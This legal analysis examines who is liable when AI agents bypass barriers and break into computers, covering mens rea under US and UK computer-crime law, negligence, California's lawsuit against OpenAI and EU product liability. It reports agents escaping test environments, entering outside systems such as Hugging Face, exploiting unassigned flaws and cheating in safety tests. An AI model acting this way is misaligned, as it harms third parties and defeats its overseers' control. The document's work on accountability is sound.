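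A court that disliked this result could turn to the question the Ninth Circuit left open. The Ninth Circuit had noted that the Assistant depended both on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. When an agent goes somewhere its user never mentioned, the company's instructions explain more of the entry than they otherwise would, and the user's direction explains less. The supplier could then argue that the deployer had entered its system. This argument is promising, but it doesn't depend on the barrier, because the shopkeeper never directed the assistant to the file in versions 2, 3 or 4 either.

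If the assistant ran on the deployer's own servers instead, the deployer could not use the defence that worked for Perplexity, which was that Perplexity's machines never communicated with the other company's. OpenAI would have an even weaker defence over Hugging Face, because its agents started from its own test environment and there was no customer to whom the access could be attributed. If American law applied to Andrew Bird's gym booking, his position would be closer to the shopkeeper's, because he ran the agent software himself. But the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, so a court might find that there was no gate for the agent to get past.

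## Whose intent counts when no person chose the break-in?

The shopkeeper's best defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is that it punishes only intentional access, and the shopkeeper never meant the assistant to break into anything. The software company that deployed the assistant and the model's developer can say the same. If all three are telling the truth, only a program chose the break-in, and the law does not treat a program as having a mind.

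Lawyers call the mental element of a crime mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Some offences require a prosecutor to prove more about the defendant's state of mind than others do, so a company can be badly at fault and still not be guilty of the crime that seems to fit.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code, a model law that many American states have adapted, ranks four levels of fault. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, compares the upper levels with their English equivalents. Applied to the shopkeeper, the four levels would look roughly like this:

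| Level | What it requires | What the shopkeeper would have to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming to bring about the result | Told the assistant to break into the file |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the result will follow | Asked for figures that were only behind the barrier, knowing that the assistant would break through it |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | Seen the assistant get past such barriers before, and sent it back unsupervised |
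| Negligence | Being unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never read a prominent warning that the assistant sometimes does this |

English law treats the second level as a kind of intention. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but knows they almost certainly will, and a jury can find that enough for murder. US federal criminal law has no general definitions like the Model Penal Code's, so courts have to work out what "intentionally" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

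People also intend the steps they take to reach a goal. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that, despite his good motive, he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a human clerk who broke into the supplier's file would have intended the break-in, even if the clerk only wanted a good report. An agent's bypass has the same structure, because the agent gets past the barrier to finish its task. In version 5, then, the assistant's conduct looks more intentional than anything the people did.

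The shopkeeper chose the goal and left the steps open, so this rule does not apply to them. It would be different if they had told the assistant to break in should it find no other way. In *Holloway v. United States*, which Ashton discusses, the Supreme Court rejected a carjacker's argument that he had not intended violence because he would have used it only if drivers refused to hand over their keys. A shopkeeper who gave the conditional instruction could hardly say that the break-in was the assistant's idea. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" would be harder to judge, since people often say it without having a crime in mind.

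Developers have a different problem because their models carry out so many tasks. Suppose a model breaks through a barrier once in 10,000 tasks. The developer can expect any particular task to go well, but over 50,000 tasks the chance of at least one break-in is more than 99%. Ashton points out that automation turns tiny risks into likely events. The developer could therefore be practically certain that its model will break into somebody's computer. This is better evidence of recklessness than of knowingly causing a break-in, because a carmaker is just as certain that some of its cars will kill people, and few would say that it knowingly kills them. Whether the developer was reckless depends on whether it had a good enough reason to run the risk.

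### Why the agent's apparent intent does not help a prosecutor

Mukherjee and Chang write that an AI system can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as getting into a protected computer, but cannot have the guilty mind that the crime requires. This also makes it harder to convict the people involved. Someone who encourages or helps another person to commit a crime can be guilty as an accessory, but Ashton explains that this liability depends on the other person committing the crime. A program cannot commit a crime, so nobody can be its accessory.

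A second doctrine, innocent agency, covers people who use an unwitting person to commit a crime, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. The law treats the sender as having done the act. An AI agent fits the courier's role quite well when its user orders a break-in, but the doctrine doesn't apply when the user did not want one, because the sender must have the guilty intention.

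Prosecutors may then turn to the person most closely involved. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Prosecutors instead charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The shopkeeper had no comparable duty to watch the assistant work, so it is harder to treat them like the driver.

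### Intentional access and reckless damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) contains several offences with different mental elements. Four of these offences matter most for agents.

| Provision | What the defendant must do | Fault required for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information | None |
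| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be damage and loss |

The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. Copying a confidential file leaves it intact and available, so the damage provisions probably don't cover the supplier's leak. The supplier would have to rely on (a)(2), for which recklessness is never enough. Subsection (a)(5)(B) would fit better if the agent had deleted the supplier's files.

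Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think (a)(5)(B) could apply to the companies whose agents escaped their tests. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), they argue that deliberately disabling a highly capable model's safeguards and running it with even restricted internet access could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They acknowledge that, when they wrote, no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

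They have a good case on recklessness, at least against OpenAI. The research paper that introduced ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had reported in May that agents strayed from their assigned targets. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that OpenAI researchers were among its sixteen authors. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one. That is far from attacking an outside company, but OpenAI's staff had also seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI switched off the filters to learn what its models could do, which is a respectable reason, but it doesn't explain why the company ran the tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere.

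Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, which is harder to show here. OpenAI intended its agents to attack the targets inside the test, which it was entitled to let them do. Nothing published so far suggests that it intended them to enter Hugging Face. Disabling safeguards made a break-in more likely, but that doesn't show that OpenAI intended one.

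Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, suggests two ways around this difficulty. One is wilful blindness, under which courts treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. This would likely cover a company that suspected its agents of breaking into other systems and stopped reading their logs so that it could deny knowing. OpenAI's lack of monitoring would count only if the company had left monitoring off to avoid finding out, and there is no evidence that it did.

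Alston & Bird also suggests that when a user gives a broad instruction to an agent they know is good at hacking, courts might consider whether unauthorised access was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. This would greatly broaden the Act. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2) because it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. That change excludes a user who should have foreseen a break-in but didn't, because such a user is careless.

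A company can also be guilty through its staff, and the Act's definition of a "person" includes corporations. Since 1909, American courts have been able to attribute an employee's guilty intention to the employer. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, the company might have been guilty through the engineer. But Mukherjee and Chang note that this rule requires a culpable human being, and when OpenAI's agents broke in, there was no human intention to attribute to the company.

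### The Morris worm

Security expert Bruce Schneier wondered why the authorities were not charging OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poor computer network security was. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris wanted his to spread widely without slowing anything down, so he made it check whether each computer already had a copy. He worried that other programmers would block it by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machines, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed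 or froze. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris, and he appealed on the ground that he had never intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had meant to get into other people's computers, so it did not matter that he had meant no harm. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

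The case shows that a person can intentionally access a computer through a program that spreads by itself, without choosing each machine, so OpenAI couldn't defend itself merely by saying that no employee had picked Hugging Face as a target. The decision also rules out the excuse that the damage went further than anyone had planned. Congress has since divided the offence into the separate damage provisions in the table, but (a)(5)(C) still requires no fault as to the damage.

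Schneier's description fits OpenAI's agents better than it fits the worm. Morris designed the worm to enter computers on which he had no account. It did not escape, since he released it himself, from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He planned the break-ins but not the crashes, whereas at OpenAI the break-in itself was an accident. A closer parallel would be a student whose worm got out of a sealed network in his own laboratory while he was testing it. The Second Circuit's reasoning would help that student, because it relied on Congress's wish to spare people who enter a computer by mistake.

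The comparison would be much stronger if OpenAI had been practically certain, when it restarted its tests in July, that the agents would get into outside systems again. A court might then treat the access as intentional, as an English court would treat the bomber's killing of the passengers. But OpenAI had closed some of the agents' routes before restarting, which suggests that it expected the remaining barriers to hold. That expectation may have been reckless, but it is hard to reconcile with practical certainty. One of Schneier's readers similarly replied that the case "looks more like recklessness" and that the Act was not meant for it.

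### A software update and an executive order

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021). The owner of a 2011 Porsche claimed that a satellite-radio signal sent during a holiday promotion had made his car's communications unit restart repeatedly, draining the battery. Porsche argued that he had not shown it intended to access the unit. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), the federal court in Georgia disagreed, holding that the access need only be something other than "a careless or inadvertent mistake".

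A claimant can easily meet this test, but it helps less against AI companies than Cohen and colleagues suggest. The owner claimed that somebody had deliberately sent a signal to those cars and that only its effect was unexpected. When an agent leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's system, this looks very much like a careless mistake from the company's side. The court was also deciding only whether the claim could go ahead. Porsche said it could not update the units remotely at all, and Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement.

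Even a deliberate update may not be enough for liability if the owner agreed to it. MTLR's *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point* (2019) describes a case about iPhone updates that allegedly damaged the phones. A California court found that the owners had not adequately alleged intentional, unauthorised access, because they had chosen to install the updates. Users who install an AI agent on their own machine could fail for the same reason if they sued its maker over the installation. That reasoning would not apply to a stranger like the supplier, who had installed nothing.

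Bowen's negligence claim failed, and the Act does not allow civil claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A victim whose complaint is that a developer built an agent badly therefore has to sue under other areas of law.

The US government has made such cases a priority without changing what prosecutors must prove. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), specifically mentions people who employ AI agents to access data unlawfully. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. They may be more likely to be investigated,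 but an executive order cannot remove "intentionally" from a statute. The order's wording also fits a person who uses AI in order to break in much better than a company whose agent did so unexpectedly.

### The gap in British law

Lawyers in Britain see a similar gap. A person commits the basic offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody at OpenAI appears to have had that intention, and raises the question of whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm to computers.

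Under section 3 of the same Act, a person can be guilty of recklessly impairing a computer, but only if they know at the time that their act is unauthorised. A developer that starts a test on its own machines is authorised to do so. British and American law therefore leave out much the same case, in which a company recklessly risks a break-in by its agent but does not intend or know of it.

A new offence could fill the gap, but it would need careful limits. Companies test whether models can hack partly to make them safer, and a broad offence might deter this testing but not the sale of untested models. It might be fairer to punish a company for continuing after its agents had broken out than for failing to predict the first escape.

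### Looking for intent in the agent

Some scholars would keep the requirement of intent and look for it in the system. Ashton proposes definitions of intent for algorithms, based on the legal definitions for humans. A developer could use them to design systems that never intend anything criminal, and a court could use an algorithm's intent as evidence of what its owner knew. If a system predictably forms plans to break into computers, its owner will find it harder to claim ignorance. Ashton does not want to put the algorithm itself on trial.

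Ashton thought it would be easier to establish what an algorithm foresaw than what a person foresaw, because an algorithm's forecasts are "presumably perfectly observable". That was a reasonable hope for a program that calculates the likely result of each move, but he recognised that some learning systems make no explicit predictions. Today's language models are also a hard case, because any plans they write down can be a poor guide to what they foresaw. A court could instead use experiments like Anthropic's replays, but the company best able to run them would often be the defendant.

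Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to be able to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, using a list of factors. They treat this as a separate question from whether the system is a legal person. In the law firm Jones Walker's summary, attributing intent "can operate without status", which avoids a long argument about machine rights. But a finding that the assistant intended to break into the supplier's file doesn't settle whether the court should attribute that intention to the shopkeeper, the software company or the developer.

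### Doing without intent

Ayres and Balkin think the search for intent is a mistake. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) proposes that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, they argue, it should require the people who design, maintain and use the program to have acted reasonably. Otherwise, they warn, companies could escape liability by giving work to machines that cannot have a guilty mind.

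Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law asks about people's actual states of mind largely to protect human freedom. If speakers could go to prison for threats they did not realise were threatening, many would keep quiet about things they had every right to say. A program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

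If a court applied Ayres and Balkin's standard to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a criminal law, it would be punishing a human user or engineer, not the program, for an intrusion they merely failed to prevent, and a human's freedom does need protection. English law tried something similar in 1960, when the House of Lords held that people intended the natural consequences of their acts, judged by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Ashton recounts that the law soon abandoned this test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin's own examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. Their proposal is much easier to defend there, and it would be a sensible basis for making someone compensate the supplier.

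Mukherjee and Chang propose a method, Operational Agency, that stays closer to existing law. It treats the way a system works as evidence of people's choices. The two compare it to the legal fictions that let courts hold corporations responsible, and would use it to strengthen existing doctrines.

The method is better at identifying poor safety design than intent, which it infers from how the system pursues goals. OpenAI had trained the research model that did most of the damage to be persistent, so the model's persistence is good evidence of something OpenAI wanted. But a company can want a model to persist at hard problems without wanting it to break into somebody else's server. The same behaviour could come from a developer that hoped for break-ins, one that suspected they might happen, or one that never considered them. A court would need the developer's emails and test results to tell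 which, the same evidence it would use to investigate intent without this method.

### What a bypass proves about intent

A bypass is some evidence that the user did not intend the means. In version 2, a suspicious supplier could argue that the shopkeeper connected the account so that the assistant would find the file. The supplier could not argue this in version 5, where the account could not open the file. But the evidence is fairly weak, because a user who wanted a break-in would also have no access to grant and might keep the request vague on purpose. What the user said, knew and did afterwards is more informative. For example, Andrew Bird's order to put the stranger back on the waitlist is better evidence of his intentions than the state of the gym's software.

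The shopkeeper did not intend the assistant to open the file in either version 2 or version 5. Opening it was lawful in version 2, so nobody needed lack of intent as an excuse. The barrier in version 5 makes the entry unlawful but does not change the shopkeeper's state of mind.

None of this shows that the developer intended the break-in. If the agent defeated its own developer's safeguard, the developer can cite the safeguard as evidence that it wanted to prevent the break-in. But a prosecutor can use the same safeguard to show that the developer was aware of the danger, which is the first step in proving recklessness. Written risk assessments, which Cohen and colleagues recommend as a defence, can similarly show that a company had good reasons for a test, but they also record what the company knew.

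Each incident also changes what a company knows. The first time an agent gets out, its developer may truthfully say that it never expected this. OpenAI could not say so in July, because its agents had already bypassed safeguards. Those earlier bypasses are better evidence of the company's state of mind than the attack on Hugging Face itself.

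## Who should have foreseen and prevented the bypass?

If nobody intended the break-in, the supplier's best route to compensation may be a negligence claim, which requires only carelessness, not intent. California generally holds people responsible for harm they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill" (California Senate Rules Committee, *AB 316*, 2025). The supplier would have to show that the shopkeeper, the deployer or the developer failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person in their position would have taken, and that this failure contributed to the leak.

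Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a defendant can be liable even if its negligence caused harm only in combination with other causes. Several parties can therefore be liable for one bypass, and none can avoid liability merely by pointing out that another could have stopped it.

American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, partly because one careless act can cost many strangers money. The supplier lost $20,000 but no property, so a court might reject its claim however careless the others had been. An injured person would not face this obstacle.

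### What a precaution costs and what it saves

A reasonable person does not take every possible precaution. In a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his test, failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would prevent only some accidents, only the losses it prevents should count.

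Suppose 100,000 people use the same AI agent, and it bypasses a barrier ten times a year in total, causing a $20,000 loss each time. The losses come to $200,000 a year, or $2 per user. Users could halve the losses if each spent $10 worth of time a year checking the agent's work. The developer could also halve them with a fix that costs $50,000 a year.

If every user checked, they would spend $1 million to prevent $100,000 of losses, or $10 each to prevent an average of $1. A user who does not check is therefore not careless on Hand's test. The developer would be careless not to make the fix, because it prevents losses worth twice what it costs. After the fix, checks by every user would still cost $1 million and prevent only half of the remaining $100,000 of losses.

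Now suppose that the assistant never bypasses anything, but publishes customer records it finds in online folders that its users left unprotected. This also causes ten losses of $20,000 a year. A user can protect a folder by changing one setting, which takes 30 cents' worth of time. The developer doesn't know which folders are meant to be public, and a system that guessed would cost $300,000 a year. Each precaution would again halve the losses.

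| Problem | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Every user checks | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 worse off |
| Bypass | Developer's fix | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 better off |
| Open path | Every user changes a setting | $30,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 better off |
| Open path | Developer's system | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 worse off |

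This is a better reason to treat a bypass differently than the argument that the agent made its own choice. Once a barrier is in place, somebody has already taken the easy precaution, and the next easiest may be to train the agent to respect it. But the reason depends on who could most easily have prevented the harm, and the presence of a barrier does not always settle that. In version 2 of the supplier example, where the assistant leaks a file that the account could open, it may also be easiest for the developer to teach the assistant not to circulate confidential files. In version 3, the supplier could have protected its own file in a few minutes.

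Some users also create more risk than the average user. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 users regularly send the assistant into other companies' systems without supervision, and that they account for eight of the ten bypasses. If these 1,000 users alone checked the assistant's work, they would spend $10,000 and prevent $80,000 of losses. A court could reasonably expect more care from them than from the shopkeeper.

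### When a later act cuts off liability

A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because of what happened afterwards. A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as cutting an earlier party's liability for the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) sets out what a defendant must prove when it blames a third party's later misconduct:

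- The third party acted after the defendant did.
- A reasonable person would consider the act a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
- The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act wrongly.
- The harm was of a different kind from what anyone could reasonably have expected from the defendant's own conduct.

A developer could hardly use this defence against a user who gave its agent a vague task, because people ordinarily use agents that way. A user may find it hard to base the defence on the agent's own bypass, because a program is not legally a third party. However, a 2014 California ruling, reproduced in Alexi's *What is the test for a superseding cause?*, defines a superseding cause as the act of a third party "or other force". That wording may cover an agent.

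It would not be enough to show that the same break-in would have been a crime if a human had committed it. Courts once treated a later crime as a superseding cause almost automatically, but according to a ruling cited in another of the council's instructions, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense*, this rule has lost its "dogmatic rigidity". Courts now look mainly at whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of act.

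Each published bypass makes it harder for developers and informed users to claim that they could not have foreseen the next one. A developer that releases an agent today can learn from its competitors' incidents, even if its own agent has never misbehaved.

OpenAI also had the warning signs from its own agents in May. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), law professor Peter Salib says that someone at the company deleted the agents' messages but did not raise an alarm. He infers that staff were used to agents trying such things, but he allows that the employee may have seen only one agent's messages. If he is right, this counts against OpenAI, because it cannot easily call the bypass extraordinary when its staff treated similar acts as routine.

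Salib also points out that these agents tried to cheat in their safety tests, which an aeroplane does not do. An AI developer therefore has less excuse than an aircraft maker for failing to anticipate an unknown flaw.

However, foreseeing a risk does not by itself make someone negligent. Every driver can foresee a crash, but most are not negligent for driving. If the shopkeeper knows that agents occasionally break into things but has no easy way to prevent it, the shopkeeper may be unable to argue that the bypass was a superseding cause. Even then, the shopkeeper may not be liable, because they were not negligent.

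### Dividing the loss

A superseding cause removes a defendant's liability. Comparative fault instead lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage, as the New York jury did in the post-hole digger case. The victim's own share reduces their compensation.

Suppose that in version 3, where the supplier left its discount file unprotected, a California jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the deployer, 10% on the shopkeeper and 20% on the supplier. The supplier can then recover $16,000 of its $20,000. For financial losses, California law lets the supplier collect the full $16,000 from any one of the other three, who must then pursue the others for their shares. If the software company had gone bankrupt, the shopkeeper could be left paying more than its 10% share.

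In version 5, the supplier had locked the file, so its 20% share would probably disappear and someone else's would have to grow. The developer's is the obvious one to increase, since its agent defeated the lock. But if the jury scaled up everyone's share proportionally, the shopkeeper's would rise from 10% to 12.5%, and the shopkeeper would owe $2,500 instead of $2,000 for the same conduct.

### California's case against OpenAI

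On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that a public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or many people share, and that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

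Neither is a negligence claim, but much of the argument would suit one. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about how securely it ran its tests.

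California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the others affected in the state's account, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

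No court has tested these allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief". Part of the claim about safeguards is undisputed, since OpenAI has itself described switching off filters for the test. The dispute is over whether that was reasonable without better isolation and monitoring. The count of 80 incidents shows that agents escaped control often, but not how serious each case was. It also supports the claim that the bypass was foreseeable only to the extent that OpenAI knew about the incidents before July. The complaint acknowledges that OpenAI and others identified some of the similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face, so those could not have warned the company in time. The signs in May and June are better evidence that it could have foreseen the bypass.

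OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also quotes the company's complaint that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair objection to suing only one company, but if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI and its competitors would all find it hard to argue that a later bypass was unforeseeable.

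OpenAI might also argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, Judge Hand ruled against the owners of tugboats that had sailed into a storm without working radios, even though few tugboat owners supplied them at the time.

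California is asking for court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to repay money and give up profits it made through those practices. In addition, it seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting misled customers instead would make the total much larger, but the orders would probably affect how OpenAI runs its tests more than the penalties would.

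The state also argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This resembles the reasoning in the invented example, where one company could prevent losses more cheaply than 100,000 people could. The argument is most persuasive for experiments, because outsiders cannot see the dangers and get no immediate benefit.

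The case is still at an early stage, and no court had reported a ruling by early December. Bonta discussed it in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The defence that California has abolished

A separate California law, Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers the shopkeeper as well as the companies, so none of them can shift responsibility to the system merely by arguing that it bypassed the safeguards on its own.

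The legislature was acting mostly as a precaution, as the California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence. The committee cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. Two opponents of the bill, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted its purpose but worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text allows a defendant to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of another person or company.

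The shopkeeper therefore cannot argue that the assistant did it by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have expected a request for a price report to end in a break-in, that no sensible precaution was available, or that the developer had ignored its own test results. The law firm Baker Botts stresses that the law does not create strict liability, so the supplier still has to prove its case.

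The new law may be hard to apply to superseding causes. A defendant who argues that an agent's bypass ended the defendant's liability is claiming both that the agent acted independently, which is no longer a defence, and that the bypass was unforeseeable, which still is. A judge will have to let the jury hear about the agent's behaviour without letting the defendant use the agent's independence as an excuse. This is workable because what a person could have foreseen does not depend on whether the agent counts as autonomous.

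### Defective products in the European Union

European law will soon allow some claims without proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that it covers software, including online services and AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people make outside any commercial activity, which could matter for agents like the one Bird used.

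A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product and, if it is software that keeps learning, how that learning affects its safety. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while writing a price report would probably be defective. An agent that uses a permission to destroy the wrong files might be too, because the test does not require that the agent bypassed a safeguard.

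A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Each published bypass weakens this defence too, because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, not only on what the manufacturer knew.

The supplier still could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals, not companies, for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have relied on it either. A person whose agent deleted ten years of family photographs would have a much better claim.

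Unlike when a jury divides fault by percentages, someone else's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes an injured person. Suppose a user carelessly switches off a safety check, and a defective agent then deletes photographs that belong to the user and to a neighbour who shares the same online storage. A court can reduce the user's compensation because the user was partly at fault for their own loss, but it cannot reduce the neighbour's compensation for that reason. The developer may be able to recover some of the neighbour's compensation from the user later, but the neighbour does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

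### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. The EU's directive imposes a form of it for defective products, but American lawyers disagree about how far courts should go. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to prove while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is, but Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies to be more careful, as it has in computer security.

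Anat Lior, also a law professor, thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. She also thinks a victim doesn't always need to know how the system works. If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

Like running a red light, bypassing a safeguard is suspicious in itself, whereas opening a permitted file looks normal until someone learns what the agent did with it. The supplier could therefore more easily prove that something was wrong in version 5 than in version 2. But the bypass alone does not show whether the fault lay in the developer's training, the deployer's instructions or the user's request.

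In the invented example, the developer has good reason to make the fix under either rule. If it is liable only for negligence, it spends $50,000 on the fix to avoid paying for losses it could have prevented, and the victims bear the remaining $100,000 in losses. Under strict liability, it spends the same $50,000 and also pays the $100,000. If it passes on the whole cost, each user pays $1.50 more a year. That seems fair, since users benefit from the assistant and the victims may never have used it.

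The stronger argument for strict liability is that outsiders don't know about some precautions a developer could take. Under negligence law, a victim has to identify what the developer should have done, but the developer holds most of the evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that even his subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A small supplier would be even less likely to get the evidence. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the harm regardless, so it has a reason to look for better precautions, including ones a victim could never find out about.

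Strict liability for developers could also make users careless about risks that only they can easily prevent, like the unprotected folders in the example. American product law partly addresses this problem by letting a defendant in a strict liability case show that someone else's negligence contributed to the harm, as in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017). A court could therefore hold the developer strictly liable and still assign part of the responsibility to a careless user.

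American courts may soon consider some of these questions. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The lawsuit concerns harm to the public from a chatbot, not break-ins by agents, but a ruling on whether strict liability applies to an AI model would matter for both.

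### Contract terms and approval prompts

Contracts can change who ends up paying. Suppose the software company's terms limit its liability to the $300 that the shopkeeper pays it each year. If the supplier recovers $20,000 from the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may be able to get only $300 of that back from the software company. The supplier never agreed to those terms, so it can still sue the software company for the whole amount. Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

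Baker Botts advises businesses that use other companies' AI tools to review such terms, because California's new law also prevents them from blaming the AI, even when they had little insight into how it worked. *Building Responsible AI Agents* (Melcher, Culp and Harned) suggests that developers, by contrast, may want to pass liability to the platforms their agents visit, but warns that the law has not settled how to divide it among developers, platforms and users. A small business usually has to accept whatever terms it is offered, so a contract may show who had more bargaining power rather than who could have prevented the loss.

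A developer could also blame a user who had switched off approval prompts, but the user can reply that the developer provided the switch. Mukherjee and Chang cite OpenAI's documentation for developers, which describes settings up to fully autonomous execution. A developer that sells this as a feature, and knows that many people use it, can hardly call its use extraordinary. Switching off the prompts would therefore rarely be a superseding cause, but a jury could assign the user some of the fault for it.

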